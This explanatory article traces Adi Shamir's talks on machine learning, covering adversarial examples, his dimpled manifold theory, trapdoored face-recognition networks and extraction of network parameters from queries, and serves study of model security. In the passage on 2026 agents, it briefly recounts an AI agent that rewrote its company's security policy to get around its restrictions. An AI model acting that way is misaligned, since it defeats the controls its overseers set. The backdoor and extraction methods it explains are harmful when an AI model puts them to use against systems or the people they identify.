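# Adi Shamir's public talks on machine learning from a cryptographer's perspective

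## Who is Adi Shamir, and what has Shamir told security audiences about AI?

Adi Shamir is an Israeli cryptographer and a professor of computer science at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Rehovot. In 1977 he, Ronald Rivest and Leonard Adleman published RSA, the encryption system named after their initials. Anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. RSA still protects a good deal of internet traffic and online commerce, according to Globes' *Israeli cryptographer Prof. Adi Shamir denied US visa*. Shamir's other famous contribution is differential cryptanalysis, which he and Eli Biham made public around 1990. The attacker gives a cipher pairs of inputs that differ in a chosen way, observes how the outputs differ, and uses enough of these pairs to work out bits of the secret key. Shamir shared the 2002 Turing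 Award, computing's best-known prize, and belongs to the American, French and Israeli academies and to Britain's Royal Society, according to The Register's *Adi Shamir visa snub* (2019).

Since 2019 Shamir has lectured on machine learning, mostly to other researchers. A much larger audience has heard him at the RSA Conference, a yearly security gathering in San Francisco. On its Cryptographers' Panel, a moderator spends most of an hour asking a few senior cryptographers about topics in the news, such as blockchain, quantum computers and voting machines. AI gets a few minutes, so Shamir's position in any one year is recorded in only a few sentences, in press reports and attendees' notes that sometimes differ in wording.

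### Neural networks and the worst input

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cat", by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit takes the numbers x₁ to xₙ from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and puts the total through a fixed function. In the networks Shamir studies that function is ReLU, which leaves a positive total alone and turns a negative one into zero:

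output = max(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b, 0)

The weights and constants are the network's parameters. A training procedure starts with random values and gradually adjusts them until the network gives the right answers on a large collection of examples. A big network has millions or billions of parameters, and an engineer can learn very little from reading them about how the network will handle a new input.

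Cryptographers are used to working with black boxes, systems that they can send inputs to and read outputs from but can't see inside. In cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers, they often choose inputs for a device and use the outputs to work out its key. Shamir has since tried the same approach to recover the parameters of neural networks.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a network misclassifies it, such as an altered photograph of a cat that a person still recognises as a cat. Such inputs matter more to cryptographers than to most people who build classifiers. Machine-learning researchers usually measure average accuracy by running the network on labelled images they have held back and counting the share it gets right. This works well if future images will come from a similar source, but poorly if an opponent gets to pick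 the image. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so even a million test pictures cover almost none of the possible inputs, and the opponent needs only one that the network gets wrong. Cryptographers therefore require the answer to stay right for every small change to the input, including the worst one. Cipher designers take this for granted, since a cipher that revealed its key on one message in a billion would be useless against an attacker who could send that message.

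Shamir (2019), in *The Insecurity of Machine Learning*, a keynote to European security researchers that September, acknowledged that deep networks had brought major gains in precision, but he found their results hard to trust when an adversary can manipulate the input. Other cryptographers have also approached machine learning with adversaries in mind. Goldwasser (2020), in *Robustness, Verification, Privacy*, presented a machine-learning audience with methods "inspired" by cryptography for checking models, training them on private data and resisting adversarial examples, all of which assume a worst-case opponent.

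Shamir made a general version of this complaint before he applied it to AI. At the 2018 panel, he contrasted cryptography, with its "precise definitions, proofs and theorems", with computer security, where "everything is mushy", and asked for ways to make security quantitative. *Cryptographic Leaders* (2018), the report of that session, includes no remark of his on AI, but a field in which nobody can prove what a system will do would likely bother him for the same reason.

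### 2017: hope for defenders, doubt about attackers

A year earlier, on the 2017 panel, he had been fairly hopeful. He said AI could help defenders by "finding deviations from normal behavior." A program can learn what ordinary traffic on a company's network looks like and flag departures from it. He expected AI to be less useful to attackers: "I doubt it will be helpful for finding new zero days." A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists when an attacker first uses it. The quotations come from Pindrop, a voice-security company that covered the session. Threatpost's *Cryptographers Dismiss AI, Quantum Computing Threats* confirms his position and gives the reason, which was that finding such flaws takes more ingenuity and originality.

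Rivest, on the same stage, doubted that AI would have much impact on security. Susan Landau, a specialist in security policy, said it could process large amounts of data but did not think it would be any good at spotting serious attacks or anomalies. This contradicted Shamir, who had said that spotting anomalies was what AI was for.

His doubt about zero-days has turned out to be wrong. At the 2025 conference, Sandra Joyce of Google described a flaw that a language model had helped the company find. According to ITPro's *RSAC Conference day two*, she said Google believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding "a previously unknown exploitable memory issue" in widely used software. In March 2026, three well-known security figures, Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos, went further and said that AI was now finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them (Otto, 2026, *Security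 leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*).

The yearly counts support them. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025, and that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Most of these flaws will never hurt anybody, since the share that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%. But a steady share of a doubled total still means roughly twice as many exploited flaws, and the count omits flaws that attackers have found and kept secret. The count also includes both grave and trivial flaws, so it is better evidence that AI finds many new flaws than that it finds the kind Shamir had in mind.

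Shamir's reason, the need for originality, has fared no better. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published a new quantum attack, found by an internal Claude model, on certain problems about structured lattices, the mathematical objects on which some newer encryption rests. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (November 2026), in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, concluded that the attack does not break the American encryption standards built on lattices. Schneier (2026), writing on 30 November with only rumours to go on, had warned in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* that a result can be a bombshell to cryptographers and still be a long way from letting anyone read live traffic. The attack still counts against Shamir's 2017 argument, because he had doubted that AI had the ingenuity to find new attacks, whatever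 their practical use.

### 2020 to 2022: networks that nobody understands

Shamir missed the 2019 panel because the American government had not given him a visa, though he had applied two months ahead. Threatpost reported that his colleagues spent part of the session complaining about it. He returned in 2020, after waiting six months for his next visa, and suggested on stage that a neural network should replace whoever was in charge of processing visas.

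Shamir then answered seriously, saying of neural networks that "we don't understand why they're working so well" and "we don't understand why they're working so terribly." Vanian (2020), in *Four takeaways from the annual RSA security conference*, attributes the difficulty of explaining their success to their size. A network can resemble a million connected calculators, and it is hard to find the few that decided the outcome. Shamir's remark about their failures concerned adversarial examples. One case known at the time was a turtle that Google's image recognition mistook for a rifle.

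Shamir then warned that, until researchers solved the problem, it "can be very dangerous" to put deep networks in autonomous vehicles or let them make life-and-death choices in medicine, as Vanian quoted him in Fortune. *RSA 2020*, a blogger's notes on the session (McLellan, 2020), includes the same condition but gives Shamir's description of such uses as the milder "inadvisable". It also reports him saying that researchers were starting to understand what was going on. "Very dangerous" is probably closer to what the audience heard, because Vanian printed a direct quotation while McLellan was condensing about fifty minutes of talk into a few pages.

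The industry put driverless cars on the road without waiting for the condition to be met. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, analysed more than 270 million miles that its cars had driven without a human at the wheel, up to June 2026. It found that they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026). The analysis is the company's own, but the gap is large. If in 2020 Shamir was predicting carnage in ordinary traffic, it has not happened, at least with Waymo.

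It is less clear that he was predicting that. His worry came from adversarial examples, and crash statistics do not measure resistance to deliberate attack because, as far as anyone knows, hardly anybody is trying to fool the cars with doctored road signs or stickers placed for the cameras. Waymo's figures are another measure of average accuracy, and a cryptographer would respond to them the same way. There is also some evidence that the cars still mishandle odd situations when no attacker is involved. In November 2026, California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt.

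By 2021 Shamir had dropped the qualifications about cars and hospitals. He said machine-learning systems were "totally untrustworthy" at the moment, and that until researchers solved the robustness problem he would worry about deploying any big system when "no one understands" it and nobody can say how it might fail. The quotation comes from a single report, Peters (2021), *Best 11 Quotes From Cryptographers' Panel*. The surrounding sentences discuss where adversarial examples come from, what they represent, and failures that nobody can foresee, so "untrustworthy" seems to refer to these problems rather than to how often the systems err.

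Carmela Troncoso, a privacy researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, thought the panel might be asking the wrong question. She proposed asking whether people want to trust the companies that use the machine and collect data for it, rather than whether they can trust the machine itself. Even a perfectly robust network would not help answer that question.

In 2022, Shamir told an audience that slightly changing a picture of a cat will make a network that is otherwise very good at recognizing cats classify it as guacamole (McLellan, 2022, in *RSAC 2022*; Infosecurity Magazine, 2022). McLellan also reports Shamir saying that the weakness "seems to be ingrained" in deep networks, since people had been looking for a cure without success, and that a small child would never make the mistake. This view was more pessimistic than the one McLellan had noted two years earlier, when understanding seemed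 to be on its way.

He also told the 2022 panel about "master faces". In papers from the year before, he said, researchers had shown that ten normal-looking faces could fool the three best-known face-recognition programs, which would match one or another of the ten to 40% of the people on earth. Only McLellan reports this remark. The 40% must be an extrapolation from the faces in some database, since nobody has tested a face-recognition program on the population of the earth. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Shamir was by then doing his own face-recognition research, on ways to stop surveillance cameras from identifying particular people.

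Dawn Song of Berkeley, who has also worked on adversarial examples, agreed with Shamir about the lack of progress. She said that thousands of papers in four years had not achieved much, and she expected the field to be struggling with the same problem in twenty years. She was far more optimistic about privacy-preserving machine learning, which lets programs compute on data without exposing it, and expected it to be commonplace within ten years.

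### 2023 to 2026: a change of mind, then agents

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, and at the next panel, in April 2023, Shamir said he had "completely changed" his mind. Schwartz (2023), in *RSA Cryptographers' Panel Talks Quantum Computing and AI*, gives the fullest account. Shamir said that until the year before, he had thought AI might have some uses in defence and very few in attack, roughly what he had told the same conference in 2017. Now he believed that ChatGPT's ability "to produce perfect English, to interact with people" would be "misused on a massive scale" and would have a major effect on social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up passwords or money. SiliconANGLE's *Ocean's roar of generative AI and expanding dark web* (2023) reports his remarks in nearly the same words but does not call the effect on social engineering "major". Whitfield Diffie,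 the co-inventor of public-key cryptography, agreed with him about the new chatbots: "What they seem to be pretty good at is human engineering."

Shamir's reversal was narrower than some coverage suggested. Cisco Talos, whose newsletter writer had not been at the conference, told readers that Shamir had been fairly relaxed about AI and security a year earlier and "did a 180". But he was already concerned in 2022, when his examples of the cat and the master faces dealt with how attackers can fool AI. In 2023 he changed his mind about how attackers can use AI, specifically for fraud by conversation, which needs fluency and patience more than originality. In these reports he does not return to zero-days, the part of his 2017 forecast that would later prove most clearly wrong.

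Two years later, there was some support for the new view. Joyce told the 2025 conference that state-backed hacking groups from more than twenty countries had used Google's public Gemini models for tasks such as polishing phishing messages. But according to ITPro, she also said Google had not yet seen them develop any fundamentally new kind of attack. Shamir sat on that year's Cryptographers' Panel. Bhasker, a security architect who wrote about the panel, attributes its views on AI to the whole group, so it is impossible to tell how much came from Shamir. In Bhasker's account, the panel held that governments cannot eliminate the risks through legislation and that the public needs quick "litmus tests" for whether an AI tool is safe to use.

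By March 2026 the conference's focus had shifted to agents, which are programs built on language models that act for a user by reading mail, booking appointments, running software and signing in to other services. Shamir said he was "totally terrified", according to both SiliconANGLE's *AI agents are about to overtake cybersecurity* (2026) and Security Point Break's *Top 5 Biggest Stories at RSAC 2026* (2026). The Security Point Break article also quotes him on an "explosive proliferation in agents". Only SiliconANGLE's article gives his reason, which is that an agent needs access to all of his files, his appointments and so on to be useful. He said, "I don't even let my wife get access to this," and that he could foresee many disasters.

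This is the old computer security principle that a program should have access only to what its job requires. The principle is hard to apply to agents because their jobs have no clear limits. An assistant that may have to do anything on its owner's behalf may need access to everything the owner can open. Jeetu Patel of the network company Cisco wanted the audience to think of agents as "digital co-workers", but he described the danger in terms Shamir could have accepted. He said that the worst a chatbot can do is give a wrong answer, while an agent can take a wrong action, and some actions cannot be undone. George Kurtz, the head of the security firm CrowdStrike, described a company that gave an agent its security policy, which the agent then rewrote to get around the restrictions. Kurtz has a commercial interest in the story, since his company sells protection against such incidents, and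 SiliconANGLE's account of it is only one sentence long.

Agents also combine two worries that Shamir had previously kept separate. If networks are as easy to fool as he had been telling the panel since 2020, an attacker who fools one with access to someone's files gets those files. He is not on record as putting it this way in 2026, and his quoted remarks are about access.

In a Cisco survey from the same week, 85% of large companies were piloting AI agents, but only 5% had moved them into production. According to SiliconANGLE, again the only source, Diffie and Song expected attackers to have the advantage for the next four to six years and defenders to gain it in the long run, as AI automates more security work. In 2017, Shamir had expected defenders to benefit first.

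## Why can tiny changes to an image fool a neural network, according to Shamir?

Shamir had only a few minutes on the Cryptographers' Panel to say that neural networks are fragile. In longer lectures to researchers, he has explained why, and his explanation has changed. In 2019 he argued that an attacker can make a network give any answer by changing roughly as many pixels as the network has classes. In 2021 he gave a different explanation, that training leaves the decision boundary, the surface where the network's answer changes from one class to another, very close to every natural image.

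In his Stanford talk *A Simple Explanation for the Mysterious Existence of Adversarial Examples* on 5 September 2019, Shamir called adversarial examples a "natural consequence" of geometry. Eighteen days later, at the European security conference ESORICS, he called them an "unavoidable consequence". He also gave the talk at MIT, where Rivest hosted him, and added that many proposed defences were unlikely to succeed.

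### 2019: changing a few pixels a lot

The mathematics behind these talks comes from *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (Shamir, Safran and colleagues, 2019). The explanation starts from the fact that, in a ReLU network, the score for each class is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant as long as no unit switches between off and on. The space of possible images therefore splits into regions, and the network is linear within each region.

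Suppose a network has two classes and gives a picture a score of 5 for "cat" and 1 for "guacamole". An attacker may change two pixels, by amounts a and b, and in the current region the scores respond like this:

change in cat score = 2a + b

change in guacamole score = a + 3b

To bring the scores to 1 and 4, the attacker needs 2a + b = −4 and a + 3b = 3, which gives a = −3 and b = 2. Each class adds an equation and each pixel adds an unknown, so with ten classes, changing ten pixels should normally be enough to reach any target class, however large the image is.

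In a real network, changes of this size will usually switch some units, and the equations then no longer hold. The 2019 paper deals with this by moving in stages:

1. Take the cat picture and any picture of guacamole, blend gradually from one to the other, and record the scores along the way. They trace a path made of straight segments.
2. Go back to the cat picture, choose m of its pixels, where m is the number of classes, and freeze the rest.
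3. Solve the current region's equations to find how the chosen pixels must change for the scores to follow the path.
4. Move until a unit switches or the path turns, then solve again with the equations that now apply.
5. Stop when the scores equal those of the guacamole picture.

The result has the guacamole picture's exact scores but differs from the cat picture in at most m pixels, because every step changes the same pixels. This only works if distance is measured by the number of changed pixels (the Hamming distance). With ordinary straight-line distance, thousands of small steps could add up to a large distance.

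The procedure can get stuck when a unit switches and the new equations lead back into the region it has just left. One spare pixel gives enough freedom to avoid this, so the predicted number of pixels becomes m + 1. The steps may also keep shrinking and never reach the target. Shamir and colleagues could not rule this out, so they have a good argument for m + 1 but not a complete proof.

Shamir and his colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image and ten classes. Their network had one hidden layer of 256 units and classified 95.72% of test images correctly. The procedure could change only the 11 pixels that vary most across the training images. Many runs failed, but the successful ones turned a "7" into each of the other nine digits using the same 11 pixels. When the target was a "3", the score for "3" rose from 2.37 to 18.69 and the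 score for "7" fell from 11.98 to 4.52, as intended. The procedure never succeeded with 10 pixels. These results match the prediction, but they come from one small network.

The paper also explains why images, with their many pixels, are such easy targets. Twenty flat boundaries can cut a space into more than a million cells. To jump to a chosen cell by changing one coordinate, an attacker needs a coordinate that pushes the point the right way relative to all twenty boundaries. There are 2²⁰ possible combinations of directions, so the attacker needs about a million coordinates to choose from. An attacker who changes two coordinates needs far fewer to choose from, because each pair can produce 40 combinations, depending on the ratio between the two changes, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of coordinates. By this estimate, about 250 coordinates should be enough to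 reach most cells. In the paper's trials, 250 covered only about 35% of the combinations, but coverage rose quickly as the number increased, and even a thumbnail photograph has thousands of coordinates.

The argument is weak for photographs because it lets each pixel take any value from minus infinity to plus infinity. If brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, the change of −3 in the example above is impossible. Shamir and his colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't apply directly to images for this reason, and that their procedure is slower than existing attacks and needs full knowledge of the network. Their 2019 theory explains why an attacker can succeed by changing a few numbers drastically, but it doesn't explain the famous picture that opens the paper, in which a network labels a cat guacamole after changes too slight for a person to see.

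### 2021: a boundary that hugs the images

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) discussed the cat example in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. They started from the fact that most patterns of pixels look like static. Natural images occupy only a thin, low-dimensional part of the space of all patterns, called the image manifold.

This manifold is like a sheet of paper floating halfway up a room, with cats on some patches and guacamole on others. Moving along the paper changes what a photograph shows, while moving up or down produces patterns that no natural photograph has. In the dimpled manifold model, the decision boundary is like a second sheet lying almost flat against the paper, dipping just below the cats and rising just above the guacamole. The network labels everything above this second sheet "cat" and everything below it "guacamole", so an attacker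 only has to push a cat down slightly to change its label. People usually picture the boundary as vertical walls between the patches, which would mean an attacker had to move a cat a long way across the paper to reach guacamole.

Training would produce such a sheet in two phases. The boundary starts in a random position. Where it lies above the paper, the cats are on the wrong side, so training pushes it down at the cats, and where it lies below, the guacamole is on the wrong side, so training pushes it up at the guacamole. Nearly all the pushes go towards the paper, and within a few passes through the data the boundary lies close to it. A slower phase then forms shallow dimples in the boundary that put each training image on its correct side.

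Shallow dimples are enough if the scores change steeply with height, and this steepness also makes adversarial changes tiny. In this model, the changes look like noise rather than faint guacamole because the attacker moves at right angles to the direction in which guacamole photographs lie, and a short step in such a direction typically spreads over all the pixels. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, has 3,072 numbers per image. Shamir and colleagues ran attacks on it with an average length of about 0.3, on a scale where each number runs from 0 to 1. Spread evenly, a change of that length alters each number by about 0.005, or between one and two of its 256 brightness levels.

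The paper's appendix complicates the explanation of the noise, because at least part of the random look comes from the attack algorithm. Attacks that limit the straight-line distance from the original image produce changes that follow the outline of the object. The well-known examples that look like static come from attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel, and these give every pixel a change of the same size, whether or not that pixel matters.

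Shamir and colleagues watched both phases directly in toy problems, where the data lay on a line in a square or on a flat sheet in a cube. The boundary moved close to the data in the first few passes and then formed dimples. Nobody can draw a boundary in 3,072 dimensions, so for CIFAR-10 they measured the average distance from test images to the boundary during training. The distance fell quickly and then fluctuated without falling further. That fits the model, although the distance was already small before training began, and dimples can't be detected from an average distance.

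They also compared attacks that stay on the image manifold with attacks that leave it. To estimate the manifold, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it. The attacks along the manifold made changes that a person can interpret, such as opening the loops of an "8" to make a "2" or shortening an aeroplane's wings to make it more like a bird. These attacks needed changes several times larger than an unrestricted attack did, while attacks off the manifold needed changes only 1% to 3% larger.

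| Images | Numbers per image | Estimated manifold dimension | Distance needed along the manifold, compared with an unrestricted attack | Ratio for a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 3.6 times | 7.0 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 6.2 times | 4.9 times |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 5.7 times | 6.5 times |

The last column makes these results less impressive. If the manifold has k dimensions out of n, a random direction is about √(n/k) times longer than its projection onto the manifold. If a network's most sensitive direction were random, an attack along the manifold would therefore have to move the image about √(n/k) times as far as an unrestricted attack. The measured ratios are close to this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For MNIST, the network was more sensitive along the manifold than it would be if that direction were random. The experiments do show that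 adversarial changes mostly leave the manifold, but this may be simply because so many directions lead off it, not because training made the network especially steep in those directions.

The newer model covers changes too small to see, which the 2019 argument did not, and connects them to training and to the place of natural images in the space of all patterns. Unlike the older model, it doesn't predict an exact number of changed pixels, such as 11. In the abstract for his March 2025 talk at INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia, Shamir still called adversarial examples unavoidable, but he attributed them to "the geometry of the high dimensional input space" and didn't mention the Hamming distance.

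### Are adversarial changes meaningless?

When Shamir presented the dimpled manifold model at MIT, his host was Aleksander Madry, whose group had proposed the best-known rival explanation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar, Madry and colleagues, 2019) argues that adversarial changes exploit real information. In this paper, a feature is any number computed from an image, and it is useful if it correlates with the correct label. Some useful features are robust, meaning that they remain useful after any small change to the image. Others are non-robust, and a small, well-chosen change can reverse them. People never notice the non-robust features, but a network trained only for accuracy will use them.

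In their central experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took each CIFAR-10 training image, picked another class at random, and altered the image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then relabelled the image to match. To a person, the new labels looked wrong. Yet a new network trained on these images correctly classified 63.3% of the original, unaltered test images, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by guessing. In a harsher version, all images of a given class received the same wrong label, so that everything a person could see pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still scored 43.7%. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the small changes carried real, general information about the classes.

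Shamir's abstract for the talk that Madry hosted, *A New Theory of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, lists this result among the puzzles that the new model could explain. The explanation uses heights above the paper. Suppose a cat lies at height 0 and the first network's boundary passes below it at −1. The attack pushes the cat down to −2, where the first network classifies it as guacamole, and the experimenters relabel it that way. The second network has to keep this point on the guacamole side, with its boundary a little above the point, at about −1. This is about where the first network's boundary was, so an unaltered cat at height 0 is again on the cat side. The same happens in reverse for guacamole.

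This answer is clever and doesn't rely on hidden features. But Shamir and colleagues support it with a schematic drawing of two classes rather than a measurement, and the drawing doesn't explain why accuracy drops from 95.3% to 43.7%. They describe the two views as complementary and link non-robust features to directions off the manifold.

The two explanations still differ on what a network learns from adversarial training, in which developers train it on adversarial examples with their correct labels. In the features view, the network learns to rely on different features, while in the dimpled manifold model, it learns much the same boundary with deeper dimples.

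The features view explains transfer better. An adversarial example made for one network often fools another with a different design, and Ilyas and colleagues say this happens because both have learned the same non-robust features. They trained five network designs on relabelled images, and the designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by another network's adversarial examples. Shamir and colleagues list transfer as their main open problem.

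The features view also has difficulties. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial examples do not use non-robust features, and in *Discussion and Author Responses* they deny that the data alone cause adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questioned whether non-robust features are as useful as they seem. According to *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), later work found that non-robust features help when a network learns from labelled examples but do poorly when it learns without labels or moves to a new task.

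### A proof, some critics and the state of defences

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved part of the manifold account for a simple case in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. They assumed that all the data lie on a flat subspace, like the sheet of paper but with more dimensions. Training changes a unit's weights only by adding multiples of the training images. If no image has a component off the sheet, the weights in those directions keep their random starting values. The network therefore responds to changes off the sheet in ways that training has not corrected.

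For a network with m hidden units, of which k are active on a given input, and a space of d dimensions, of which ℓ lead off the sheet, they proved that with high probability

steepness off the sheet ≥ √(kℓ / 2md)

If half the units are active and nine tenths of the dimensions lead off the sheet, this is about 0.47, regardless of the network's size. They also proved that, under stricter conditions, the same direction works for every input on the sheet and only the step length varies.

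These conditions are severe, because only the first layer can be trained and the off-sheet dimensions must far outnumber the hidden units. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, the formula allows only about eight hidden units. Melamed and colleagues attribute this restriction to their method of proof, and their experiments with deeper networks showed the same effect. They leave open whether the result holds for curved manifolds, which real images presumably form.

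The proof also suggests a different cause from the one in the 2021 paper, though Melamed worked on both. According to the 2021 paper, networks develop steep scores off the manifold because this makes training easier. In the 2023 proof, the steepness is left over from the random starting weights. If that is the main cause, developers can reduce it with two simple methods that Melamed and colleagues found, which are starting with smaller random weights or using a standard penalty that shrinks all weights during training. In their tests, smaller starting weights made attacks off the manifold harder but had almost no effect on attacks along it.

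The dimpled manifold model quickly drew criticism. Yannic Kilcher, who explains research papers on YouTube, disagreed with it in a 74-minute video in June 2021, proposed a "Stretchy Feature Model" instead and published replication code, according to Let's Play Index's *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) links the weakness to how hard it is to separate the classes on the manifold itself. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another possible cause, superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units, so the features overlap.

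In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimated the number of dimensions in the set of inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. Natural CIFAR-10 photographs of one class vary in roughly 10 to 20 dimensions. For an ordinary network, the set of confident "cats" had about 3,060 of the input space's 3,072 dimensions, and random samples from it looked like static. A set with nearly as many dimensions as the whole space passes close to every image, so any photograph of a dog is near an input that the network confidently classifies as a cat.

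This agrees with part of Shamir's account. The 2021 paper describes "vast half-spaces of pseudo-images" above and below the manifold, which networks label as cats or guacamole although they look like neither. But the newer explanation doesn't rely on clinging or dimples. Salvatore and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to the large number of dimensions that each of a network's classes fills. Across 18 networks, they found that the harder a network was to fool, the fewer dimensions its classes filled. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that reducing the dimensions would make a network safe.

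At the 2023 Heidelberg Laureate Forum, where prizewinners in mathematics and computing meet young researchers, Shamir said there was no effective way to recognise adversarial examples, Mihai reported in *Can You Tell Cats Apart from Guacamole?*. Slightly rotating the famous cat picture that a network labels "guacamole" makes the network answer "cat" again, but this is a poor defence because other researchers have 3D-printed objects that fool networks from many angles.

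Researchers have had more success making networks resist such changes than recognise them. The ordinary network that Salvatore and colleagues tested got about 95% of normal CIFAR-10 images right, but none once an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. One of the most robust networks, from 2023, still got 71% right under the same attack. Training can therefore make invisible changes much less effective, but an attacker could still get a wrong answer on about three images in ten, even though the network only has to tell ten kinds of object apart. This does not refute the 2019 prediction that adversarial training cannot remove adversarial examples, because that prediction was about attacks that could change pixels without limit.

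### Networks that fail to recognise chosen people

Since at least 2023, Shamir's lectures have also included an attack that changes the network instead of the image. In the abstract of his Heidelberg lecture, *The Insecurity of Deep Neural Networks*, he promised to cover "trapdoored systems" alongside adversarial examples. In *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, the research behind this attack, Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) studied face-recognition networks that compare two photographs and report whether they show the same person. They found that altering a small fraction of such a network's weights can make it err only on chosen people, in ordinary photographs and without any disguise.

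When they altered the network to stop it recognising one celebrity, it failed to match two photographs of that person between 97.02% and 98.31% of the time across the ten celebrities they tested. In another test, it classified Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson as the same person 98.47% of the time. Accuracy on everyone else fell by less than 0.05% in most cases. Hiding all ten celebrities in one network lowered the attack's success rate for each by no more than 1.01%.

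A buyer who measured only average accuracy would therefore notice almost nothing. Adversarial examples arise from the same gap between average and worst-case performance. The attacker needs access to the network before anyone uses it, so the danger is greatest for people who download ready-made models from strangers. Shamir made this point in Heidelberg. Mihai quotes him as saying that "hackers can easily embed hard to detect trapdoors into open source models", because nobody understands what the individual weights do.

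## Can a neural network be copied from its answers alone?

The attack that Shamir and his colleagues described in 2019 required full knowledge of the network, including every parameter, but companies often keep their parameters secret. Shamir later lectured on how an outsider could recover a network's parameters by sending it inputs and reading its answers, which researchers call model extraction. He gave the lecture as *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* at Stanford in May 2024, the Technion in June and Tel Aviv University in December. By January 2025, when he spoke at RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, he had renamed it *Can You Recover a Deep Neural Network From Its Answers?*, the title he also used at the University of Toronto on 31 March 2026.

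Shamir says that a ReLU network can be copied from its answers alone in a manageable amount of computing time. The method has mostly held up, though it needed repairs, but the main experiment behind the lecture recovered much less than claimed in the later abstracts.

### The parameters as a secret key

The lecture treats a network like a block cipher. AES, the standard block cipher, passes each block of data through many rounds. Each round combines a linear step, which mixes the whole block, with a non-linear step that works on small pieces of it. A network similarly combines linear weighted sums with non-linear ReLUs. In both, the non-linear step is public and the secret is in the linear one. The parameters therefore correspond to the key, and the attacker's queries to chosen plaintexts, which are messages the attacker picks and has encrypted.

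In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov argued from this comparison that it would be surprising if networks resisted copying. Cryptographers took decades to design ciphers that withstand chosen-plaintext attacks, while developers design networks to be accurate and rarely consider such attacks. A copy would save a thief the cost of training and make it easier to prepare adversarial examples.

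ReLU networks also have a weakness that ciphers are designed to avoid. Changing one bit of a cipher's message scrambles the result, but a ReLU network's output changes in exact proportion to a small enough change in its input. Shamir's 2019 attack also relied on this proportional response. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, name it as a key reason why fast extraction is possible.

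### From a uniqueness theorem to an attack

Shamir's history of the problem starts with the mathematician Charles Fefferman. Fefferman and Markel stated in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output* (1993) that, technicalities aside, a network's outputs for all possible inputs determine its architecture and all its parameters. Fefferman discussed the question at length in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* (1994). In his Technion abstract, Shamir compared recovering a network this way to finding a polynomial's coefficients from enough points on its graph, as two points determine a straight line.

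The theorem shows that there is only one network to find, but it gives no practical way to find it. It also applies to units that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, and does not cover ReLU networks. In a ReLU network, doubling a unit's incoming weights and constant while halving its outgoing weights leaves every output unchanged, so an attacker can at best recover an equivalent copy.

In 1993, Rivest and Avrim Blum proved that even deciding whether some three-unit network fits a fixed list of inputs and outputs is NP-complete, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind Shamir's lecture, explains that this does not necessarily protect a black box, because the attacker can choose the inputs rather than work from a fixed list.

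In their 2020 attack, Carlini and colleagues used that freedom to copy a network with one hidden layer and about 100,000 parameters, trained on the MNIST digits. The attack took about three million queries and less than an hour, and the copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003. For deeper networks, the number of queries grew polynomially, roughly as a fixed power of the number of units, but the computing time grew exponentially, doubling with each extra unit in a layer. In practice, the attack worked only on networks with up to three hidden layers and a few tens of units in each layer after the first.

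### Reading weights from a bend

Take a network with two inputs and one unit:

f = c · ReLU(2x₁ − 4x₂ + 1)

The attacker knows the network's form but none of its numbers. Suppose c is positive and the attacker holds x₂ at 1 while varying x₁. The output stays at zero until x₁ reaches 1.5, then rises with slope 2c. The input (1.5, 1) is a critical point, where the unit switches between off and on.

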